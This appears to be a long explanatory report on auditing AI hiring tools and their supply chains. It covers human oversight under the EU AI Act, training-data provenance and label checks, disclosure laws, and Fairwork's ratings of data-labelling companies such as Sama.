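| Tool is right (1,900) | 1,805 stay right | 95 become wrong |
| Tool is wrong (100) | 40 stay wrong | 60 become right |

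The final number of errors is 40 + 95 = 135, up from 100. This increase would be easy to miss in the usual management figures. Reviewers changed 155 decisions, an override rate of 7.75 per cent, which suggests that they were neither rubber-stamping the tool nor ignoring it. They also reached the right answer in 93 per cent of cases, which shows a problem only when compared with the 95 per cent that the tool got right on its own.

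In general, let *e* be the share of the tool's decisions that are wrong, *c* the share of those mistakes that reviewers correct, and *r* the share of right decisions that they reverse. Review reduces the number of errors only if

*c* × *e* > *r* × (1 − *e*).

Here the left side is 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03 and the right side is 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475. Reviewers who caught the same share of mistakes would break even if they reversed about 3.2 per cent of correct decisions instead of 5 per cent.

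The result also depends on the tool's error rate. If the tool were wrong in 200 of the 2,000 cases, the same reviewers would correct 120 mistakes and create 90, reducing the total to 170. Their review reduces errors only when the tool's error rate is above about 7.7 per cent. An employer that switches to a more accurate tool but keeps the same reviewers and procedure could therefore find that review now adds more errors than it removes.

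Counting errors treats them all as equally bad, which they may not be. For example, the tool's 100 mistakes may all be rejections of good applicants, while the reviewers' 95 may all be interview invitations to weaker ones. The retailer then pays for 95 unnecessary interviews, and 60 people get a fair chance that they would otherwise have lost. Many people would accept that trade, and a regulator might too, since Article 14 aims to limit risks to fundamental rights. The auditor should report the two kinds of error separately.

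### Experiments on human reviewers

In one of the largest relevant experiments, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), the European Commission's Joint Research Centre asked 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some received advice from a system that discriminated and others from one programmed to be fair. The professionals were equally likely to follow either system, and their oversight did not prevent discrimination when the advice was discriminatory. Participants showed less gender bias with the fair system, but their own biases still affected their decisions. In later interviews, they said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted guidance on when to override the AI.

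A newer experiment suggests that biased advice can mislead people who would otherwise choose fairly. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 528 online participants chose between candidates for 16 occupations, with simulated AI recommendations in some conditions. Participants selected candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no AI or an unbiased one. When the AI favoured one group, participants also favoured that group in up to 90 per cent of cases. Professional recruiters might resist biased advice more, but the Joint Research Centre's results give little reason to expect that they would.

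In some fields, experience does reduce automation bias, but it doesn't eliminate it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with category suggestions supposedly from an AI system, 12 of which were deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists chose the right category 82 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80 and 20 per cent.

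These experiments looked for harm from bad advice. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments to compare people working with AI against either working alone. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat the better of the two when people were more accurate than the AI, and to fall short of it when the AI was more accurate, which fits the arithmetic above. Most of the tasks were artificial, so the average is a poor guide to any particular employer, which would have to test its own recruiters.

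### Green's critique and the replies to it

Ben Green, a US scholar of technology policy, drew a stronger conclusion from earlier evidence. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022), Green surveyed 41 such policies and argued that people cannot perform the oversight they require. Green also argued that the policies do further harm by making faulty algorithms look acceptable and shifting blame from agencies and vendors to the official who approved the decision. Green proposed institutional oversight instead, under which an agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works, and win approval after democratic public review.

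The AI Act partly addresses this. It names automation bias, requires overseers to have authority and support, and keeps duties on the provider even when a human makes the final decision. But it does not require the evidence Green wants, so an employer can assign a trained recruiter to oversee the tool without measuring whether the recruiter improves its decisions.

A second reply is that removing the human would usually be worse. If a tool rejects an applicant because it misread a scanned certificate, a recruiter can correct that in a minute. This is true but a weak objection to Green, who does not propose leaving algorithms unsupervised. Some of Green's allies claim more. *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, states that there is "no evidence that it actually works" as a way for human oversight to mitigate risks. That is too strong, given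 the experiments in which a person and a machine together did better than either alone.

The most constructive reply is to work out when oversight succeeds. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) is by researchers from computer science, psychology, law and other fields who met at a seminar in 2025. It defines oversight as a deliberate activity whose effectiveness depends on how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. By that definition, a signature on each decision does not by itself make oversight effective.

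The framework separates the task (ranking applicants) from the oversight of the task, and divides oversight into three layers. Real-time overseers, such as recruiters, correct individual outputs. Systemic overseers, such as the tool's developers, look for patterns over days or weeks and may retrain the tool. Compliance overseers enforce laws and contracts. Faults that no single case reveals become much less of a problem, because someone other than the recruiter is responsible for reviewing the cases together.

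Five conditions have to hold for any of these people to succeed:

- The relevant information is available to them.
- They notice it.
- They interpret it correctly.
- They are able to intervene, which requires skill, authority and willingness.
- An effective intervention is feasible in the time they have.

A recruiter who never learns that the tool mishandles foreign qualifications fails on the first, and more training in spotting errors would not help.

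Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which overseers must pick out signs of trouble from ordinary variation. In the worked example, if a manager only tells reviewers to be more suspicious, they will probably correct more of the tool's mistakes but also reverse more of its right decisions, which can make the overall result worse. Reviewers need better information to distinguish the tool's mistakes from its right decisions.

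The framework includes a template for auditors to document who oversees what. Its creators tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, it exposed a risk that two official overseers would each leave the job to the other. This is useful, but they have not shown that organisations with a completed template make fewer mistakes.

### What an auditor should measure

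An auditor can easily calculate the override rate but can learn almost nothing from it alone. The auditor needs to know how many wrong decisions reviewers correct and how many right ones they reverse. Counting either requires knowing which decisions were right, and in hiring there is no record of that.

The best way to test whether recruiters catch the tool's errors is to plant some. The auditor adds invented applications to the normal queue, such as one that meets every stated requirement but has a very low score, and checks whether the recruiters notice. Airport security similarly inserts images of fake weapons into scans of real luggage. The auditor should also plant applications with correct scores to see how often recruiters reverse them. For real applications, a panel of experienced recruiters who can't see the tool's scores could judge a random sample.

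The planted errors should be rare and no more obvious than real ones. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) found in *Rare items often missed in visual searches* that people missed about 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, and about 30 per cent when only one in a hundred did. An auditor who plants too many errors will therefore overestimate how well the reviewers catch real ones.

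The test is slow because small samples give imprecise estimates. If reviewers catch 12 of 20 planted errors, their true detection rate could plausibly be from 36 to 81 per cent. If they catch 60 of 100, the range is about 50 to 70 per cent. Estimating the rate of wrongful reversals takes even more cases. If reviewers reverse 10 of 200 correct decisions, the true rate could be between about 2 and 9 per cent, a range that includes the break-even point of 3.2 per cent in the worked example. At the same reversal rate, the auditor would need about 1,000 correct decisions to be fairly sure that the reviewers were doing harm.

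**Time per case** is easier to check. A long time doesn't prove that the recruiter was thinking, but nobody can read a three-page CV in four seconds. The auditor should look at the distribution, because an average of one minute could come from a morning of careful review and an afternoon of clicking through cases without reading them. Some companies buy human review as a cloud service, and their auditors need to get these times from the supplier.

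The auditor should test a recruiter's **authority to stop** the tool in practice, for example by asking the recruiter to halt it in a drill and seeing how long that takes, who has to agree, and what happens to waiting applicants. If recruiters have complained about the tool several times and nobody has ever suspended it, the auditor should also find out who decided to keep it running, and why.

The auditor should also compare overrides across groups, because reviewers may overrule the tool more readily for men than for women. The 2026 amendments allow an employer to use ethnicity and other especially sensitive data to detect bias where strictly necessary, but one condition is that no other party gains access to it. For such data, an outside auditor may therefore have to write the calculation, have the employer run it and check the result by other means.

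### Records of what reviewers did

*Article 12* requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. The logs must help identify risks, support monitoring after sale and let the deployer monitor the system's operation. Remote biometric identification systems are the only ones for which the article expressly requires a record of who verified the results. A recruitment tool could therefore log every score without recording who reviewed it.

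The paper *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that when people and AI work together, logging inputs, outputs and errors is not enough to comply with the article. It proposes recording when authority passes between human and machine, where oversight took place and who was responsible for the final decision. This is a persuasive account of what an auditor needs, but it is doubtful as a reading of the law, because the legislators required a record of the human reviewers in the biometric clause and did not do so for hiring.

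A good record would also preserve what the reviewer saw. *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval*, a post on the Commission's Futurium forum, gives the example of a clinician who overrides a confident AI recommendation. Six months later, the hospital may be unable to show what confidence score the clinician saw or which version of the model produced it.

Article 26 requires deployers to keep logs for at least six months. A retailer that deleted its logs after six months would have only half the year's evidence at a yearly audit. The duty covers only logs under the deployer's control, and if the tool runs on the software firm's servers, that firm may hold most of the logs. Employers should settle in the contract who keeps the logs, and set a retention period of more than a year if they expect a yearly audit.

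### A recruitment tool built on another firm's model

Recruiters can understand a recruitment tool's limits only if its provider does, but the provider may have built the tool on a language model from a much larger company. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) studied this situation with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*. They turned the Act's requirements into a checklist for a tool that uses another company's model to read CVs, score applicants and draw up a shortlist. They conclude that missing information about the model makes it harder for the provider to show compliance and, in turn, for the employer to oversee the tool. They have not yet tested the checklist in a quantitative study.

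The Act gives authorities more information about a general-purpose model than it gives firms that build on the model. *Article 53* requires the model's developer to prepare one set of documents for the AI Office and national authorities, which receive it on request, and another for firms that want to integrate the model. *Annex XI* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) lists the minimum contents of the first set, and *Annex XII* (European Commission) lists those of the second.

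| Information about the model | Authorities (Annex XI) | Firms that build on it (Annex XII) |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and number of parameters | Yes | Yes |
| Type and origin of the data, and how the developer curated it | Yes | Yes |
| Amount of data and its main characteristics | Yes | No |
| Methods for detecting biases in the data | Yes | No |
| Main design choices and what the model optimises for | Yes | No |
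| Results of the developer's evaluations | Yes | No |

The omission of bias detection is particularly awkward because the firm that sells the recruitment tool has to deal with the risk of discrimination. The firm does not receive the developer's methods for finding bias, and neither would its auditor.

However, Annex XII is only a minimum. Article 53 also requires the developer to give these firms enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties under the Act. A recruitment firm could argue that it needs the bias results to do this. The developer could reply that the same article protects its trade secrets. Developers of open-source models are exempt from preparing either set of documents unless the model poses systemic risk, but an auditor can examine an open model directly.

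The Act relies on contracts to fill much of the remaining gap. Article 25(4), as amended, requires the provider of a high-risk system and the supplier of its model to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply fully. The European Union's 2026 amendments also made breaches of this duty punishable by a fine of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover. This strengthens the small firm's position, since the large developer now risks a penalty too. But the firm still has to negotiate the terms, and it may hesitate to report a supplier it cannot replace.

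If the firm instead turns an existing general-purpose AI system, such as a chatbot, into a hiring tool, the firm becomes the provider, and the original provider must supply technical documentation, disclose known failure modes and give targeted access for testing. The original provider can avoid these duties by clearly specifying that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A sentence in the terms of use might be enough. An auditor should read those terms early, because they may mean that the firm has no right to the documents it needs and perhaps no permission to sell the tool.

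Many companies seem to rely on trust instead. For *Trust and Transparency in AI* (2025), McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues interviewed 15 people at companies in Ireland and the UK that use AI in their core business. Ten said they had to have blind faith in third parties' compliance, and two described financial pressure on auditors to approve that compliance. The researchers found the participants through their own professional networks, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

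Even without the missing documents, an auditor can test whether the tool ranks women below equally qualified men by sending it matched applications. Goyal and colleagues' experiments suggest that many queries can largely make up for limited access in this kind of test. But the auditor needs the developer's help to explain the cause of any bias or predict where else the tool will fail.

The contract should at least require the developer to announce changes to the model before they take effect. Otherwise the tool's error rate could change without warning, and recruiters who had learned to spot the old version's mistakes would keep looking for those instead of the new ones.

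## Auditing training datasets: the Data Provenance Initiative

An auditor has to examine the training datasets to explain why a recruitment tool is biased, or to find out whether its vendor had a right to use the data. The auditor should assess three things separately: where the data came from and on what terms, whether its labels are right, and under what conditions people produced it. A dataset can do well on one and badly on another. For example, every applicant may have consented to the use of their old job application, but the applications may still have been labeled carelessly.

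A dataset contains almost no evidence of labellers' working conditions, so auditors have to look for it at the companies that employ the labellers. Auditors can check the origin and labels from the data and its records, if someone kept them.

### Tracing 1,858 datasets

*The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known audit of where training data comes from. Volunteer researchers and legal experts examined 1,858 text datasets in 44 popular collections. Developers use these datasets for fine-tuning, a later stage of training in which a language model learns, for example, to follow instructions. People repackage such datasets repeatedly, often under a new licence, so the file a developer downloads may be several steps removed from whoever wrote the text.

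For each dataset, the researchers gathered every licence statement they could find on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code, three sites where people shared or indexed datasets. They then looked for a licence that the creators had applied to the data itself, because the licence in a code repository may cover only the software. They sorted the licences by permitted use and, if a dataset had several, used the strictest. Volunteers also read roughly 500 academic papers to trace the text to its original sources.

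The sites listed no licence for 69 to 72 per cent of the datasets. After the search, the figure was about 30 per cent, so most of the missing licences existed and nobody had copied them across. Where a site did list a licence, it was often wrong. The researchers' counts show what a developer could expect from a label that permitted commercial use:

| Site | Datasets labelled for commercial use | Creators did permit it | No licence found | Creators allowed only non-commercial or academic use |
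|---|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 519 | 67% | 22% | 11% |
| Hugging Face | 462 | 38% | 35% | 26% |
| Papers with Code | 351 | 89% | 9% | 2% |

Mahari and colleagues also report that the sites' labels were too permissive for 29, 27 and 16 per cent of all the datasets. These figures are easy to misread because they include restricted datasets for which the site listed no licence. A developer who sees a blank entry at least knows that the licence needs checking.

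The figures in the last column may be too high. The researchers treated OpenAI's terms of use, which forbid using its models' output to build competing models, as a non-commercial licence. These terms made up about 12 per cent of the licences, and it is disputable whether they bind someone who only downloads a dataset that another person generated. More fundamentally, the audit checked only what the datasets' creators had declared. Creators who copied text from websites may have had no right to license it.

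These figures describe 2023, and Papers with Code has since closed. The initiative's later paper, *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech and Video* (2024), traced nearly 4,000 public datasets back to their sources. Fewer than a third of the datasets had restrictive licences themselves, but more than 80 per cent of the source content in widely used datasets carried non-commercial restrictions. The paper also found that web crawling, synthetic data and social media platforms such as YouTube had overtaken all other sources for speech and video since 2019.

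*Consent in Crisis* (2024), also from the initiative, examined 14,000 web domains that supply large text collections. Website owners can state limits on crawling in their terms of service or in robots.txt, a file that lists the pages crawlers should avoid. In the year to 2024, new robots.txt rules put about 5 per cent of the text in C4, a widely used web dataset, completely off limits. For C4's most important and best-maintained sources, the share was 28 per cent. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45 per cent of C4. A page that allowed crawlers in 2022 may forbid them now, so a useful record of where text came from needs the collection date as well as the address.

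### Checking the labels

Labels are the answers a model learns from, such as "harmful" or "harmless" for a message. The usual first check is to have two people label the same items independently and see how often they agree. Raw agreement is misleading if one answer is much more common than the other. If 20 of 100 messages are harmful, someone who marks all 100 harmless without reading them will still agree with a careful colleague on 80.

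Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Suppose two annotators each mark 20 of 100 messages harmful, and they agree on 84:

| | Second annotator: harmful | Second annotator: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| First annotator: harmful | 12 | 8 |
| First annotator: harmless | 8 | 72 |

If both had handed out their 20 "harmful" labels at random, they would have agreed on "harmful" for 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent of messages and on "harmless" for 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent. The expected agreement is therefore 0.68. Kappa is the annotators' improvement on chance, divided by the largest improvement possible:

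κ = (0.84 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.5

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. People often call 0.5 "moderate", but no pass mark suits every task. The table is more informative than kappa alone because it shows that when one annotator marked a message harmful, the other agreed only 12 times in 20. Kappa also depends on how common each answer is. If each annotator had marked only 10 messages harmful and they had still agreed on 84, kappa would have been 0.11. An auditor should therefore ask for the counts as well as kappa.

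Even a kappa of 1 wouldn't show that the labels are right. Suppose the recruitment firm tells its labellers to mark an application as weak if it shows a gap of more than six months between jobs. The rule is easy to apply, so the labellers will agree almost every time. Their labels will penalise people who took long parental leave, many of them women, and the tool will learn to do the same. The fault is in the firm's instructions, so having more people relabel the applications with the same instructions won't reveal it.

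The auditor therefore needs the instructions, including earlier versions, and a second opinion from experienced recruiters who have seen neither the instructions nor the labels. If the recruiters agree with one another but not with the labels, the instructions are a likely cause. If the recruiters disagree among themselves, "strong" and "weak" may be too vague for any label to be clearly right.

It helps if the data-work company kept each annotator's answer, not just the majority vote, but such records may not exist. Verma and colleagues report that developers tend to see documenting their data as time-consuming and optional. They link this to poor labelling practices and inaccuracies, especially in datasets from outside vendors.

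### What 300 random items can show

Rechecking a million labels by hand is impractical, so auditors check a random sample. Suppose an auditor checks 300 labels and finds no errors. If 1 per cent of all the labels were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 correct ones would be 0.99^300, or about 5 per cent. The auditor can therefore be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below about 1 per cent. In a dataset of a million labels, up to about 10,000 could still be wrong.

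This limit is roughly 3 divided by the sample size. To lower it to 1,000 faulty items in a million, the auditor would have to check about 3,000 items and find no faults. The calculation also assumes that the checker recognises every fault. If a checker notices only half of them, finding none in about 300 items shows only that the rate is below about 2 per cent.

Faults also tend to cluster. For example, one supplier might have labelled all the Swahili messages, which make up 0.2 per cent of the data, and got most of them wrong. A random sample of 300 messages has about a 55 per cent chance of containing no Swahili at all. The auditor could draw a separate sample for each language and supplier, but only after tracing the data to establish who labelled what.

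### Closed, merged, deleted and generated data

Everything so far assumes that the auditor can open the dataset. For most leading commercial models, outsiders can only query the model, and its outputs are poor evidence of what it was trained on. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model can memorise a text without reproducing it. A model can also output, word for word, a passage that was never in its training data, by joining fragments from elsewhere. An auditor with a list of datasets has some ways to test whether the developer used them, but discovering a dataset that the developer left off the list is much harder.

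Merging datasets causes problems even when the data is public. About 30 per cent of the dataset licences that Mahari and colleagues examined had a "share-alike" clause, which requires anyone who adapts the data to release the result under the same licence. Someone who combines two datasets with different share-alike licences may be unable to satisfy both. People frequently overwrite the original licence terms. The original sources can also go unrecorded, and the creators of 7 per cent of the datasets did not identify the web pages they had used.

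If a developer or a hosting site has deleted the data, the auditor has only a description and no data to check it against. A stored digital fingerprint can show whether a surviving copy matches the original, but it cannot restore deleted data.

Model-generated data can be hard to trace, because it comes from a model whose own training data may be closed. In the 2023 audit, 45 per cent of the datasets with non-commercial or academic licences were synthetic, compared with 13 per cent of those open to commercial use. Kappa is also much less useful when models do the labelling, because two copies of the same model will agree on nearly everything, including their mistakes. Using different models is only a limited fix, since they tend to share mistakes too.

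### The EU's public summary

Laws could help by making developers disclose what outsiders cannot discover. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models, including open-source ones, to publish a summary of their training content. Models that were already on the market have until 2 August 2027. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the contents:

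| Source of the data | What the developer must publish |
|---|---|
| Large public datasets | Names and links |
| Scraped websites | Names of the crawlers, collection dates, and the top 10 per cent of domains by amount of content (fewer for small companies) |
| Data licensed from rights holders | Whether there is any, and whether it is text, images or something else |
| Other private datasets | Names of the main ones if publicly known; otherwise a general description |
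| Output of other AI models | Names of the models, if they are on the market |
| Human-labelled data that the developer commissioned | A description in the developer's own words |

Developers report the amount of text by choosing one of three ranges, the middle of which runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticises this vagueness. The campaign group had proposed that developers give precise figures for the size and composition of datasets.

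For the first year, the Commission had no power to enforce the rule. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found only four explicit summaries in January 2026, none of them from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Mistral or xAI, plus a Microsoft document with a similar structure. On 2 August, the Commission gained the power to fine developers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

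Compliance then improved quickly. Two of the three researchers work at the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, which keeps a public count. The lab published *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* on 7 August 2026. By early December, its *GPAI Training Transparency* page listed 80 summaries, along with 46 models that seemed to need one but for which the researchers could find none. All six companies had published at least one summary.

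The summaries are mostly poor. The lab grades each one for transparency and for usefulness to people who want to enforce their rights. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received a C+ and a D+, while the small French developer Pleias received an A+ for both. In August, the lab found that no developer had listed the websites it crawled, although the template requires this. Most named Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, but did not say which version they had used, so readers could not tell which pages it included.

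A low grade does not prove a breach of the law, because the researchers score up to 242 details and treat optional fields as compulsory. They also worked only from the published document, so their grades do not show whether a summary is true. Even a summary with a high grade may contain little information. In January, the image-model company Bria got an A for usefulness after reporting that it had trained only on licensed data, about which the template requires very little.

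The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests to developers on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Under the Commission's notice, the office may check whether a developer has filled in the template correctly, but not whether particular works were in the training data.

### California's AB 2013

California's law on training data, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to generative AI systems that are publicly available to Californians. The developer must post a "high-level summary" of its datasets that covers at least twelve topics, according to the court ruling quoted in Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026). The topics include the sources, the number of data points, any copyrighted or personal material, and whether the developer bought or licensed the data. The law also requires developers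 to describe the types of labels, but not to say who applied them.

The disclosures have no template, so readers will have trouble comparing companies. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes the first documents from OpenAI and Anthropic as broad and general. Shen and colleagues also point out that AB 2013 assigns no agency to enforce it. The state's Attorney General would probably have to rely on California's general law against unfair competition, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. A developer that admits to using copyrighted books may face a far more expensive lawsuit, so it has a financial reason to stay vague.

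xAI sued to block AB 2013 in December 2025, calling it a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) reports that a federal judge refused on 4 March to suspend the law while the case continues. xAI appealed, and CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)*, a page from an advocacy group that supports the law, gives later in 2026 as the expected time of a ruling. xAI has meanwhile published an EU summary for its Grok 4.5 model. This makes it harder to believe that any summary would destroy the value of its data, although the two laws require different details.

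### Article 10 and the quality of data

The EU summary and AB 2013 require developers to describe their data but set no standard for its quality. Article 10 of the AI Act does, requiring providers of high-risk systems to use training, validation and testing data that is relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. Providers must also manage data preparation, including labelling.

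For recruitment tools, Article 10 will apply from December 2027, and the provider will assess its own compliance. The public will not see the result, though the authorities can demand the datasets. The phrase "to the best extent possible" sets no numerical threshold for an auditor to apply. A provider might recheck 300 labels, find no errors and consider the check complete, while an auditor might reasonably expect a separate sample from each supplier.

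Even with good data, an auditor has to test the tool to find out whether it is fair. Shen and colleagues note that a representative dataset does not guarantee an unbiased model. Nor is one necessary, because developers can give under-represented groups more weight during training.

### Annotators and suppliers

Shen and colleagues list seven kinds of information about how data reaches a developer. They connect existing laws with three of these (collection, consent and licensing) but with none of the other four, which are the vendors, their contracts, the data workers, and the full history of a dataset.

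The EU template puts commissioned human labelling under "other sources", together with material such as books that the developer scanned itself. A developer could probably comply by writing that contractors had rated the model's answers. It would not have to name the labelling company, describe the instructions, or disclose whether anyone measured agreement between raters. If it bought a finished dataset from a data-work company, it could leave out the name as long as the dataset was not publicly known.

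Even a fuller disclosure would need checking. Shen and colleagues compare these laws with American food labelling. Random tests in 1994 found that 48 per cent of products misstated their vitamin A and C content, yet the agencies responsible stopped random testing. An auditor with confidential access could compare a developer's summary with its contracts and labelling records without publishing either.

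The Commission can revise the template, and it would help to add questions about the number of annotators, the countries they worked in and how often they agreed. The annotators' instructions may be a trade secret, but these answers would reveal little to a competitor. Developers could name their suppliers to the AI Office in confidence. An auditor appointed by the office would then know which companies to contact about the instructions and the annotators.

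## Auditing data-work companies: Fairwork and Sama

An auditor who knows which company labelled a dataset can ask it for the instructions and the annotators' answers. To find out how the company treats those annotators, the auditor needs other evidence, because a payroll file can omit unpaid hours and a policy against bullying doesn't show what managers do. Fairwork, a research project run by the Oxford Internet Institute and the WZB Berlin Social Science Center, rates companies on their working conditions and has rated the data-work company Sama twice.

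Sama labelled data in Kenya and Uganda for clients including Meta, Microsoft and Walmart. It recruited people who had lived in poverty or lacked access to formal jobs, a practice called impact sourcing. Its ethical reputation helped it win clients and investors.

### Five principles and ten points

Fairwork's score is out of 10, with two points for each of five principles. A company can earn the second point only if it has earned the first. Fairwork (2025) sets out the thresholds, which the table shortens:

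| Principle | First point | Second point |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | At least the minimum wage for all hours worked, paid on time | At least a living wage |
| Conditions | Protection from risks such as strain and traumatic content | Paid leave and help with medical costs |
| Contracts | A clear contract that lasts as long as the project | The option of a permanent job after three years; severance pay |
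| Management | No bullying, and a right to appeal against discipline | Explanations of automated decisions; limits on surveillance |
| Representation | Freedom to organise without reprisal | A recognised union, or a real say in running the company |

The researchers read company documents, question managers and interview workers confidentially for about an hour each. They do not try to interview a representative sample, so the interviews can show that a policy is failing but not how often. Outside reviewers score the anonymised evidence separately. The company then sees the provisional score and can send more evidence.

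Fairwork awards a point only when it has enough proof that the company meets the threshold. This is nearly the reverse of limited assurance, where finding no sign of a problem is enough. Fairwork's rule gives companies a good reason to cooperate, but it also means a missing point may reflect either bad conditions or thin evidence.

### Sama's first rating

Sama invited Fairwork to study it in early 2023 and did not pay for the work. *Fairwork AI Ratings 2023* (Cant, Ustek Spilda et al., 2023) describes 46 interviews and two weeks of fieldwork at two sites in Nairobi and one in Gulu, Uganda. The researchers met some workers through the company and found others through personal contacts, without Sama's knowledge. This was a sensible precaution, since one worker told them that managers usually shouted but had stopped because the researchers were on the floor.

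The researchers initially found that Sama met none of the ten thresholds. Many workers were on one-month or three-month contracts, and some had worked on such contracts for years. Workers described unpaid overtime, sexual harassment and a "culture of fear". Sama's top managers said they hadn't known that one-month contracts were widespread. Throughout this time Sama held B Corporation certification, a private label for companies that meet social and environmental standards.

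After seeing the findings in August 2023, Sama agreed to 24 changes. It raised base pay by up to 15 per cent, promised to make 12 months the default contract, and began phasing out software that monitored workers' screens. Some changes were only promises to look into measures such as giving employees more say in decisions. Sama's published score was 5 out of 10.

### Why the score fell to three

For the follow-up, Sama refused access to its sites and would not approve a company-wide survey. Fairwork recruited through unions, worker organisations and social media, and interviewed 32 current or recent workers out of a workforce of more than 3,300. Workers with grievances may have been more likely to come forward. In the same round, Fairwork rated a much smaller company, Humans in the Loop (HITL).

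| Principle | Sama, 2023 | Sama, 2024/25 | HITL, 2024/25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Conditions | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Contracts | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Management | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Representation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | **5** | **3** | **6** |

Sama's score fell mainly because Fairwork changed what it counted. In 2023 Fairwork gave points partly for commitments, but in 2025 it counted only existing policies and practices. It could not confirm that Sama had carried out seven of the 24 commitments.

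Sama lost the living-wage point because its calculation left dependants out of the food costs. It had promised to follow the Anker method, which estimates what a typical household needs and divides the cost among its earners. If food costs $50 a month per person, for example, a family of four with two earners needs $100 from each earner, but Sama's approach would count only $50. Sama lost the paid-leave point because workers on casual contracts had no paid leave or health insurance. Both faults came from the company's rules, so site visits would probably not have earned Sama either point.

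Conditions at Sama probably improved between the two ratings, even though its score fell. Sama had scored 0 before it made any promises, and by 2025 its contracts matched the length of its projects and it had ended the screen monitoring. The earlier published score of 5 is therefore more likely to be misleading than the later one.

The 2025 rating was still lenient about overtime. Sama had changed its overtime policy in 2023, yet workers again described compulsory meetings and corrections outside paid hours. Sama changed the policy again, and Fairwork accepted this as enough for the minimum-wage point. A stricter auditor would have waited for a few months of pay records and compared them with workers' login times in the labelling software. That test would cover every worker without relying on complaints.

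HITL, based in Bulgaria, gives annotation work to refugees and people in conflict zones. It had about 125 active workers per quarter. *Fairwork AI Ratings 2024/5* (Alyanak, Brittain and colleagues, 2025) credits it with 14 changes. It raised minimum pay from €4 to €5 an hour and began asking at least a tenth of its workers each quarter how much money had reached them. The first check showed that bank fees, currency conversion and taxes could take up to 40 per cent of expected earnings in some places. HITL then capped its partners' deductions at 10 per cent. The check is cheap and very useful because it tests what workers receive, not what they are promised in the contract.

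HITL's score rests on 19 survey responses and six interviews, and on several rules that were only weeks old when the research ended, so it does not show that HITL treats its workers twice as well as Sama. HITL earned both management points partly by promising to revive its complaints procedure, while Sama's similar promises earned no points because it had not yet carried them out. HITL's annotators are also freelancers with no paid leave.

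A low Fairwork score does not mean that workers would have been better off elsewhere. Vota (2026), in *IFC Checked Sama's Fire Exits. Nobody Checked the Client Exit*, recounts a randomised trial with 1,115 young people in Nairobi who had applied for Sama's training. Those who got the training and a referral to a job at Sama earned 37 per cent more per month than the comparison group, while those who got only the training earned no more than the comparison group. The trial compared Sama with the local job market, whereas Fairwork compared it with a minimum standard, so a job at Sama could be better than the alternatives and still pay less than a family needs.

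### Thirty suppliers and four ratings

Sama was one company in a large industry. *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, by Silva for the Dutch research group SOMO, used public sources to find that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia had at least 30 data-work suppliers between them. Amazon appeared to use 18, and Google and Microsoft 15 each. Fairwork had rated only four of the 30, and all four scored below 5. Two guaranteed the minimum wage, none guaranteed a living wage, and one protected workers' freedom to organise.

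The real number of suppliers is surely higher, since the search could find only public relationships. Alyanak and colleagues identified 116 outsourcing firms that do data work, 94 per cent of which had at least some workers in the Global South. *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) found data work in 43 of the continent's 55 countries. Online platforms, which pay people by the task, do no better than the outsourcing firms. Fairwork (2023) rated 15 of these platforms, gave three a score of 5, and found no evidence that four others met any threshold.

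Two of the suppliers objected when SOMO contacted them. Appen replied that it had since introduced pay rates equivalent to at least the local minimum wage and that it offered wellness services to people on sensitive projects. Scale AI called Fairwork's evaluation "overly subjective in key areas". It added that people on its Remotasks platform are independent contractors who choose their own hours, and that its safeguards keep their earnings at or above the local minimum wage.

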